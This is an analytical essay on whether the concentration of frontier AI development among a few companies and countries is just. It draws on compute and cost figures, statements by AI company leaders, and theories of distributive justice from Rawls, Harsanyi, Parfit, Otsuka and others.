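# Distributive Justice and the Concentration of Frontier AI Development

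## How frontier AI is concentrated and how its concentration is defended

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them. Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy concerned with how people should share benefits, burdens and positions of power.

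Frontier AI development is concentrated when one or a few organisations build the technology and decide how it is used. Some defenders of this arrangement expect it to do more for the worst-off than any alternative would. Critics reply that nobody can check such claims, and that they benefit those who make them. The worst-off are the group with the poorest life prospects under a given arrangement. Writers disagree about whether to identify that group within one country or across the world. The choice matters a good deal for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States, while most of the very poor live elsewhere.

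### What can be concentrated

A complaint about concentration in AI may concern any of five things. Development is the work of building a model, including choosing what to build. Ownership covers the chips and data centres, the finished model and the shares in the company. Decisions about use determine who may use a model, for what purposes, at what price and with which safeguards. Access is who can actually use the model. Income is the money that comes from AI, whether as revenue, pay, dividends or a rise in share value.

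Ownership and decision-making power are the easiest pair to confuse. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) notes that millions of people may hold shares in a listed company while its managers run it, and that state ownership can leave an industry in the hands of a small political elite if the state is not democratic. Some AI companies widen the gap between ownership and control by giving their founders shares with extra votes. Furendal's most extreme example is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Anyone with a pension may draw a little income from Meta's AI while having almost no say in it.

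Companies can develop frontier AI without owning most of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from a rival developer, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines.

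Access is the least concentrated of the five. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count. They use the product on terms that the company can change. By contrast, anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The developer still decides what to build, but it gives up control over access and most decisions about use, since users can modify the model and strip out its safeguards.

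These distinctions matter because an argument that justifies one kind of concentration may not justify another. Suppose that training a frontier model takes a single enormous data centre. That would be a reason to have few developers, but not a reason for a small group of shareholders to keep the profits. Ownership could change without a second data centre. A sovereign wealth fund could hold the shares, or a company could pay part of its profits in stock to a democratically controlled citizens' fund, both of which Furendal lists as ways to change who owns AI companies.

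### A few firms, one nation or many

Concentrated development can take several institutional forms. In late 2026, a few competing private companies develop the models and raise the capital, their boards and managers make the main decisions, and governments regulate from outside. Furendal calls this the private ownership model and observes that under it citizens can only react to decisions that companies have already made, or try to set limits on them.

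A single national project would put one government in charge of frontier AI development, either by building its own laboratory or by taking over existing companies. The usual precedents are American: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, and Operation Warp Speed, which funded Covid vaccines. Furendal takes these as evidence that public research could bear the cost of frontier training, given the political will. He regards nationalisation as a much more radical step, though states have nationalised valuable industries before.

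In a single international project, many states would share the funding and control of frontier AI development. Supporters in Europe call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together.

The three forms are hard to rank from more to less concentrated. An international project with one laboratory and forty governments on its council would have fewer developers than the present industry but give far more people a say. A national project could have one developer and public ownership, yet leave every decision to a very small circle of officials. So when someone claims that no "less concentrated" arrangement would work as well, it is fair to ask which of the five things they mean and which alternative they have in mind.

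### The figures in late 2026

Computing power, or compute, is the best single measure of who can build frontier AI. Epoch AI estimated the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference (running finished models for users). It measured compute in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. These are the newest figures that cover all five developers on the same basis.

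| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

It is uncertain whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks first, because their intervals overlap almost entirely. The five developers' combined share is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how many of the world's AI chips are in use. Epoch AI estimated total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to enter service after sale, or about 12 million if they take six. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the larger figure and 51 percent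 of the smaller. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15 percent. The rest likely goes to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to systems other than language models, such as those that choose what appears in a social media feed.

That is less concentration than one would expect from the public debate, but it may increase. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In a deliberately crude projection, Epoch AI assumes that the top two developers start with a fifth of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. On those assumptions, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five.

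Ownership of the chips is already much more concentrated than their use by frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Of these companies, only Google and Meta appear in the table above.

Cost explains much of this. The "cost of training" often refers only to the final training run, which produces the released model. The most expensive final run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which has data to July 2026. But final runs are a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went on producing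 training data and on experiments, many of them unsuccessful. Staff are also expensive. In an earlier study, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model to research staff, and only 2 to 6 percent to energy.

The sums have since grown again. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending went to serving paying customers rather than to development. A newcomer that wanted to build instead of rent would face an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

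The frontier may be less closed than those figures suggest. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests. This means that the open models match the scores the leading closed models had four months earlier. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports.

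These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out any that the leaders have kept private. A short lag also does not prove that the followers could lead. Most of the money is spent on finding out what works, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns this from the leader could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A follower four months behind may therefore depend entirely on another company's earlier work.

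Frontier AI is even more concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Revenue is more lopsided still. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also have few employees relative to their revenue. In May 2026 Epoch AI put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, higher than at any technology company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

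### The argument from benefit

Defenders of the concentration of frontier AI say or imply that a person who cares about the poor can accept it because the poor will benefit. Stated in full, this argument from benefit has three premises.

1. *The necessity premise.* No feasible, less concentrated arrangement would yield gains as large or as safe.
2. *The delivery premise.* The gains will in fact reach the worst-off.
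3. *The moral premise.* An arrangement is just if the worst-off do best under it.

The conclusion is that concentrated development is just. The argument is a reconstruction, since none of the developers whose statements appear below sets out all three premises and draws the conclusion. They usually assert something close to the second premise, sometimes argue for a version of the first on other grounds, and leave the third unstated. Writing the argument out lets readers disagree with one part at a time.

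The argument needs the strong claim that the worst-off will gain more from concentrated development than under any feasible alternative, because its moral premise is about the arrangement under which they do *best*. The weaker claim that they will gain something is not enough. Suppose their present prospects are 100, on some scale of how well a life is likely to go. If concentrated development would raise them to 110 and a public project would raise them to 125, the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. The weak claim is the one made in speeches, and it is much easier to believe, since a technology that helps to cure malaria will help poor people under almost any system of ownership.

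The strong claim can also be true when the weak one is false. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, and would push the worst-off down to 95 under concentrated development but to 90 under every other arrangement, then concentration is best for them even though they end up worse off than before. Some safety arguments take roughly this form, and a defender who relies on one should not describe it as a promise of abundance.

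Another difficulty is that, as they stand, the first two premises do not quite establish the strong claim, because a smaller total can leave more for the worst-off if a larger share of it reaches them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concentrated development produces gains of 100 and 5 percent go to the worst-off, who receive 5. A less concentrated arrangement produces gains of only 60, but 15 percent go to the worst-off, who receive 9. The necessity premise holds, since the alternative's gains are smaller, and the delivery premise holds, since some of the gains reach the worst-off. The worst-off would still do better under the less concentrated arrangement.

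In general, write *G* for the total gain under an arrangement and *s* for the share of it that reaches the worst-off, with *c* marking concentrated development and *a* any feasible alternative. The strong claim then requires

*s*(c) × *G*(c) > *s*(a) × *G*(a), for every feasible *a*.

Concentrated development is better for the worst-off only if it multiplies the total gains by more than it divides their share. In the example, it produces 1.67 times as much in total, but the alternative gives the worst-off three times as large a share, so they get less under concentration. A defender of concentration must therefore compare how much of the gains reaches the worst-off under each arrangement, as well as how large the gains are. Safety adds another factor, the probability that the gains arrive at all. Multiplying by that probability is not enough, because a catastrophe could leave the worst-off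 far below where they began.

The necessity premise needs a comparison with named alternatives, including the national and international projects described above, and a definition of "feasible". An arrangement may be infeasible because no one could build it, because there is no time, or merely because powerful companies would oppose it. In the last case, the companies could make it feasible by dropping their opposition. The high cost of training shows that somebody has to raise a great deal of capital, but governments have done that before, so the cost alone does not establish the premise.

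Defending the delivery premise requires showing how gains from a data centre in the United States would reach a poor household, and why we should expect them to. The gains might come as cheaper or better services, as wages, or as tax revenue that a government spends on the poor. One version of the premise, the trickle-down claim, holds that gains to those at the top spread downward without deliberate redistribution. Other versions depend on somebody deciding to redistribute, which makes them partly predictions about politics. Averages are of little use as evidence that the poor benefit, because a country's income per head can rise while the incomes of its poorest tenth stay the same.

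No amount of economic data could establish the moral premise, so a person could accept every empirical claim about AI and poverty and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this premise. The premise's closest precedent is the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls, which holds that social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. But Rawls put other requirements, including equal basic liberties, ahead of that principle, whereas in this argument the position of the worst-off is sufficient by itself.

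### What developers say about the poor

The people who run AI companies often talk about sharing the gains from AI. At a Saudi-linked investment forum in November 2025, Elon Musk described a future in which machines have ended poverty and everyone receives a "universal high income" from the state. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, looks forward to "radical abundance" with the gains fairly distributed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent a year and pay the proceeds as a dividend to every adult in the United States. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at the UCL Policy Lab, collects these proposals in a critical essay and argues that in all of them governments would spread the returns while the chips, models and platforms would stay with their present owners.

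Of the five things that can be concentrated, these proposals concern income. Altman has since moved some way towards access. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reported in May 2026 that he now favours "universal basic compute", which would give people a portion of AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment. All of the proposals take the present developers as given and deal with what to do with the proceeds, so none of them defends concentrated development. They also mostly define the worst-off within a single country. A dividend for American adults would pay nothing to a farmer in Malawi, and Hertz remarks that the founders have said strikingly little about who would pay for people in countries without a frontier AI company.

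OpenAI's founding documents are broader in scope and vaguer about amounts. Its 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI kept that mission when it reorganised its corporate structure in 2025. Read strictly, the mission is the weak claim applied to everyone. It gives no priority to the worst-off and does not compare how they would fare under another arrangement. The charter commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, but also to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. That would leave fewer developers at the most important moment. OpenAI justifies this second commitment by the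 danger of a race, not by its effect on the poor. Axios notes that OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 treat concentrated wealth and power as a risk of AI.

The fullest statement about poor countries by the head of a frontier developer is still *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024. One of its five main sections is about economic development and poverty. Amodei notes that income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and writes that if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for the developing one, "we should view that as a terrible moral failure". He is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent things, because intelligence directly helps invention, whereas corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments that work hold back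 an economy.

Amodei is fairly optimistic about health. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, roughly a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He points out that top-down campaigns eliminated smallpox and have nearly eliminated polio. Better modelling could improve such campaigns, and some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine or the release of altered mosquitoes, make distribution easier because health workers do not have to find and treat each patient repeatedly. Amodei thus gives a mechanism for the delivery premise, which is rare in this literature. He says the outcome also depends on a huge effort in philanthropy, global health and political advocacy, so he is not making a trickle-down claim.

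Amodei is more tentative about growth. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology, as mobile phones spread through Africa via the market. For the first half, he cites East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 percent a year late in the twentieth century. He calculates that 20 percent growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years, but only the ten-year estimate is about right. Starting from $2,000, income would reach about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level, but only about $5,000 in five, and population growth would reduce both figures. He adds that the scenario is "not what happens by default", and that automation may make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to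 do so.

In the essay, Amodei hopes that the worst-off will benefit, gives some reasons, and admits that they may not. He does not make the strong claim, and he never compares what poor countries would receive from a few private companies with what they would receive from a public or international project. He has not since become a defender of corporate concentration. In a Fortune report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), he describes himself as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came about "almost by accident". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns of concentrated economic power and supports progressive taxation.

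Amodei does defend a lead for one group of states. In the section of the 2024 essay on peace and governance, he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then have military superiority as a threat, and would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. This comes closer than anything else in these statements to linking concentration with benefit to the poor. But Amodei wants the lead in order to keep authoritarian governments from dominating the world or abusing their own people, and the gains to other countries are an inducement to accept it. This is in tension with the essay's earlier section, which treats helping the poorest countries as a moral duty with no such condition. A very poor country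 with a hostile government would be owed help under that duty, but the entente strategy would offer it none until its government changed course.

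## What benefit to the worst-off means

The closest precedent for the moral premise is the difference principle, which Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The principle is only one part of his theory, and someone applying a rival principle could judge the same arrangement differently.

### The difference principle

Rawls proposed two principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions taken together. The first gives everyone the same claim to a full scheme of basic liberties, including the vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, under which people with equal talent and motivation have equal prospects whatever class they come from. They must also satisfy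 the difference principle, which requires them to be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

Pablo Gilabert's *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* (2015) explains that the basic liberties take priority over fair opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. At least in reasonably favourable conditions, a society may not trade one for another. For instance, it could not suspend elections to raise the wages of the poor.

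The scheme has two steps. The first rules out every feasible arrangement that violates equal liberty or fair opportunity. The second selects, from the arrangements that remain, the one that gives the worst-off group the best prospects. The moral premise is only the second step. Whether an arrangement with a handful of very powerful companies would pass the first step is a separate objection, so we assume for now that it would.

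Rawls measured prospects by a person's expected share of "primary goods" over a whole life. These are things people want whatever else they want: basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that come with positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Gilabert applies the difference principle only to income and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* applies it to powers and positions as well. The choice between these readings matters for AI. If only income counts, a generous dividend could satisfy the principle even though its recipients have no say in what the technology does. If powers count too, someone has to weigh the dividend against the loss of that say, and Rawls never supplied precise weights.

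Rawls roughly defined the least advantaged as a group rather than the single unluckiest person, and suggested identifying them by either the income of unskilled workers or half the median income. Later he limited the group to people who take a full part in economic cooperation, and left serious disability to other principles. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, among others, criticised him for this. He also thought that people who are able but unwilling to work must support themselves where there is plenty of work. If AI were to take over much of paid employment, there might not be plenty of work, and it would be unclear whether people without jobs still count as cooperating. Leaving them out would be perverse, since they might well be the people the technology hurts most.

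The word "greatest" separates the principle from the weaker claim that the poor will gain something. Rawls asked for more than a gain for everyone because he took equal shares as the starting point. People who end up with less can ask for a reason, and a gain of one dollar is a poor reason if another workable arrangement would have given them a thousand. Rawls did allow higher pay where it encourages work that benefits the worst-off, a concession that the philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked.

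### Three arrangements compared

An invented example shows how much the choice of principle matters. A society has three groups of equal size and can develop frontier AI in three ways. The figures represent how well people's lives go, and each extra unit is the same size of benefit no matter who receives it.

| Arrangement | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dispersed development | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
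| B: concentrated, unshared | 12 | 22 | 100 | 134 |
| C: concentrated, with binding sharing | 18 | 28 | 70 | 116 |

C has a smaller total than B on the assumption that sharing reduces the total, for instance because investors put in less when they keep less.

Every group is better off in B than in A, so a chief executive could truthfully say that concentrated development had raised all three groups, including the poorest. But B fails the difference principle if C is feasible, because the worst-off have 12 in B and could have had 18 in C. If C is not feasible, B passes. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on what else the society could have done.

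In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) distinguish two kinds of theory. Some set a standard we can check by looking at the actual distribution, such as equal shares. Others tell us to maximise something, and we cannot judge how well a society meets them without knowing the alternatives. The difference principle is of the second kind, so a defender of B has much to gain from showing that C would never work.

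Utilitarians choose B because they care about the sum of benefits, and B's sum is 18 units higher. They can still strongly support redistribution, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If the figures in the table were incomes, and well-being rose with the logarithm of income, a utilitarian would choose C. But the figures measure well-being, so they already account for the greater benefit of a dollar to the poor.

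Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit named the Priority View, falls between the utilitarian position and Rawls's. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, defines it as the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. One way to apply it is to transform each group's figure so that gains count for less as the figure rises, and then add up the results. With square roots, B scores higher than C, by 18.15 to 17.90, but with natural logarithms C scores higher, by 10.47 to 10.18. The ranking changes because logarithms favour the poor more steeply. A small gain to someone at 12 counts 2.9 times as much as the same gain to someone at 100 with square roots, and 8.3 times as much with logarithms. Parfit conceded that the view does not specify how much priority to give, and that we have to use our judgement. So a defender of unshared AI wealth can be a sincere prioritarian, but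 only one who gives the worse off mild priority.

Parfit distinguished priority from equality. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, he observed, but not because other people are lower down. Similarly, on the priority view, benefits to the poor matter more because of how badly off the poor are, not because others are richer. A prioritarian therefore does not object to the gap between 12 and 100 as such, and would see no benefit in a crash that destroyed the fortunes of AI shareholders and helped nobody. Critics who object to the fortunes themselves need a different principle, or evidence that great wealth does harm.

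Harry Frankfurt offered another alternative in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If the threshold for enough is 15, only C brings all three groups up to it. The same is true of any threshold above 12 and no higher than 18, but at 11 both B and C pass, and the principle does not rank them. Its great practical advantage is that it needs no list of alternatives. With a threshold of 15, B fails whether or not C is feasible, while Rawls would have to approve of B if nothing better for the worst-off were possible. Its weakness is that somebody has to set the threshold, and the people who would pay to bring everyone up to it have an interest in setting it low.

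Suppose that AI raised the best-off group in A from 30 to 90 and left everyone else unchanged. The worst-off have 10 either way, so the difference principle in its simple form ranks the two outcomes equally. *Original position arguments* reports Sen's objection that a change which helps somebody and hurts nobody should count as an improvement. It also describes the usual repair, which is to compare the second-worst-off if the worst-off do equally well under two arrangements, and so on upwards. The repaired principle favours the change. Parfit pointed out that some of Rawls's wording is stricter and requires equal shares unless inequality is to the advantage of the least favoured. Read literally, that wording would rule out the new fortunes, since the worst-off gain nothing from them. Anyone who defends those fortunes by saying that AI billionaires harm nobody is relying on the repaired version.

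### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or interests. He called this imagined situation the original position. In 1971 he suggested that people in it would be very cautious and use the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome. Since any of them might turn out to be worst-off, they would protect that position first.

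The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin disastrous. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. He also imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid but close to home, the other excellent but a flight away in Chicago. The worst outcome of the first choice is a dull job, and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore recommends the dull job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the job in Chicago.

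Harsanyi proposed a better rule, under which people who do not know who they will be assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected well-being. In the example, expected well-being is 44.7 in B, 38.7 in C and 20 in A, so people behind the veil would choose concentrated, unshared development.

Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle directly, with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life from the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, because he is less fortunate, even though the drug would do far more good for the other patient.

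A Rawlsian can answer the pneumonia case quite easily, because the difference principle governs the basic structure of society and the prospects of large groups, not a doctor's choice between two patients. But that answer doesn't address the deeper objection, which is to giving the worst-off absolute priority. If the table included another arrangement with scores of 18.1, 19 and 20, the difference principle would prefer it to C because the worst-off would gain a tenth of a unit, even though the middle group would lose 9 and the best-off 50. Rawls could reply only that real economies are unlikely to offer such choices.

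In his later work Rawls stopped relying on maximin to defeat what he saw as the strongest rival to the difference principle, "restricted utility", which guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income and then maximises the average. It resembles the futures that AI executives describe, in which the fortunes remain and the state guarantees everyone an income. With a minimum of 11 it selects B, and with a minimum of 15 it selects C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, maximin makes sense only when all but one of the alternatives carry grave risks, and a decent minimum removes those risks. Rawls argued instead that restricted utility would leave a dejected underclass, dependent on welfare and withdrawn from public life, and that it lacks reciprocity, because above the minimum the rich may gain at the expense of the poor.

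Philosophers still dispute what people behind the veil would choose. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that they would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no probabilities to work with. A reply in the same journal, *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, objects that Gustafsson's models assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group.

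### Otsuka's defence

The philosopher Michael Otsuka agrees with Rawls's conclusion but not with his argument for it. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025, draft) starts with the appeal to reciprocity. Suppose strictly equal shares would leave all three groups at 9, because nobody would have much reason to train or take risks. Rawls imagined a society that moves away from equality step by step. Everyone gains until it reaches C. Beyond C, the best-off can gain only if the others lose, so the society should stop at C.

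Otsuka replies that the order of the steps is arbitrary. The points along the way are just different tax rates, and we need not consider high taxes before low ones. Everyone also gains from a direct move from equal shares to B. Once B is the reference point, a move to C makes the best-off worse off. Mutual advantage over equality is therefore not enough to choose between B and C.

In his own argument, he compares the complaints that particular people could make. Under C, the best-off already have 70 and the worst-off have 18. Choosing B would raise the best-off to 100 by lowering the worst-off to 12, which would be hard to justify to a person at the bottom. The best-off can complain that C leaves them with 30 fewer units than B, but they would still be far ahead of everyone else.

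Otsuka also uses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain why Harsanyi's gamble behind the veil is the wrong model. A family with a healthy child and a disabled child can move to the city, where the children would score 20 and 10, or to a suburb, where they would score 25 and 6. The suburb gives the higher total, but Otsuka, like Nagel, thinks it more important to help the disabled child. If the family instead has only one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled, the expected score is 15.5 in the suburb and 15 in the city. Choosing the suburb is then reasonable, because the possible gain and loss belong to the same person. The veil of ignorance, with equal chances, treats the family with two children as if it had one, turning a conflict between people into a risk that one person takes for her own sake.

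The argument is persuasive, though it does not support absolute priority in every case. Otsuka accepts that the size of each person's gain or loss affects the strength of their complaint. If the losses at the bottom were slight and the gains at the top vast, restricted utility might be preferable. He follows Rawls in assuming that economies do not produce this pattern, but an economy in which AI multiplied the returns to capital might.

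The worst-off may also be different people under different arrangements. Otsuka compares an economy built on information technology, which rewards mathematical skill, with an industrial one, which rewards manual skill. Under the difference principle, the lower-paid group earns $50,000 and the higher-paid group $75,000 in either economy. Under restricted utility, the figures are $40,000 and $100,000. A mechanic earning $50,000 in the first economy could have earned $100,000 in the second under restricted utility, so she loses a great deal under the difference principle. Otsuka still favors the principle because he thinks whoever was worst-off under restricted utility would have the stronger complaint overall, but he finds the case less decisive than when the same people are worst-off under every arrangement. AI could change who is worst-off in this way, for example by making programming cheap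 while plumbing stays expensive. The table above doesn't show this problem because each group keeps the same rank throughout.

### What people choose behind a veil

Two sets of experiments have tested versions of the veil of ignorance on real people. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe groups of five students who had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. The experimenters then assigned each student at random to an income class and paid them accordingly, so the students chose without knowing which class they would be in. More than three-quarters of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed floor. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the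 option closest to Rawls's view.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups whose members had richer or poorer plots. They chose whether an AI assistant should concentrate on helping players with richer plots, which would give the largest total harvest, or those with poorer plots. Participants who did not know which plot they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know, and were more likely to endorse that principle on reflection. Concern for fairness, rather than political views or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

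The two results are more compatible than they look because the experiments offered different choices. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered a guaranteed floor, and most groups chose it. Weidinger and colleagues let participants choose only between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off, so nobody could choose a compromise. Preferring to help the worst-off in a game is also much weaker than giving them absolute priority across a whole economy. The finding about risk supports Otsuka more than Harsanyi, since it suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance consider what is fair to others as well as their own possible bad luck. Overall, the experiments support concern for the worst-off, and a floor was the most popular way to express it, though a student who wanted a floor of 11 would still accept B.

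### From a society to an industry

Rawls said little about technology. Gabriel (2022) counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice* and tries to fill the gap in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Iason Gabriel is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, yet he concludes that AI should do more than the industry's leaders usually promise.

Gabriel argues that society's main institutions consist of people and technical systems working together, and that AI now shapes how some of them operate. Courts use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, welfare agencies use algorithms to decide who is eligible, and lenders use them to decide who gets a mortgage. Rawls gave two reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution, and Gabriel thinks both apply to these systems. The first is that the systems profoundly affect people's life chances. The second is that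 they affect what Rawls called background justice, the conditions that keep many separate and individually fair transactions from adding up to a society in which the poor must accept whatever terms the rich offer.

If that is right, all of Rawls's principles apply, including the requirement that people can see and accept the reasons for how institutions treat them. The difference principle rules out any system that makes the worst-off worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. It also requires AI systems to "make the worst-off as well-off as they can" compared with alternative designs. Gabriel denies that private innovation followed by redistribution is enough, because the design of a system can create or prevent inequalities, especially of self-respect, that later payments cannot repair. This counts against proposals to leave AI companies as they are and send everyone money.

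His argument is about AI in use, however, so it does not show that the companies that build AI fall under the same principles. A model that helps a court decide on bail is part of a public institution, but the firm that trained it may be only a supplier. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that some philosophers restrict the basic structure to institutions with legal powers of coercion, which excludes private corporations. Others look at how profound an institution's effects are, and by that test a company whose products change the whole labour market has a good claim to belong. Gabriel is unsure how far his argument extends beyond core institutions, but he holds that even developers outside them have a duty not to undermine just institutions.

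Even if frontier AI companies belong to the basic structure, applying the difference principle to one industry at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a society has two industries, AI and construction, and two groups, programmers and builders. AI could yield 10 for programmers and 1 for builders, or 4 for each. Construction could yield 1 for programmers and 10 for builders, or 4 for each. Applied to each industry separately, the principle selects the equal split, because it gives the worst-off group 4 rather than 1. Both groups then end up with 8, but they would each have 11 under the unequal split in both industries.

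So a Rawlsian should ask which complete set of institutions, including taxes, schools, labour law and the AI industry, does best for the worst-off. Defenders of concentrated development can fairly say that a company need not share its own profits if the tax system redistributes them. C could be B with different tax laws. But they cannot cite the good done by AI products in isolation, or a company's charitable pledges, as proof that the arrangement is just. Rawls left the application of the difference principle to legislators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and did not want courts to enforce it as a constitutional right. On his view, the principle applies to how a parliament organises the economy in which an AI company operates, not to how the company runs itself.

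### National or global

So far we have assumed that we know which population's worst-off to count. Rawls developed his principles for a single society, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he refused to extend the difference principle to the world. He thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that a people should bear the consequences of its own choices about saving and industry. He did think richer peoples have a duty to assist "burdened" societies, whose circumstances prevent them from sustaining decent institutions. This duty is more like Frankfurt's line than the difference principle, because it ends once a society can manage its own affairs, however large the remaining gap in income.

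Charles Beitz had already argued the opposite in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He wrote that trade and investment bind countries into a single scheme of cooperation that produces benefits and burdens, so the reasons for a difference principle within a country also apply across borders. Thomas Pogge added in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) that nationality is as much an accident of birth as class or talent. Global rules on trade, property and borrowing strongly shape people's lives, and people choose those rules.

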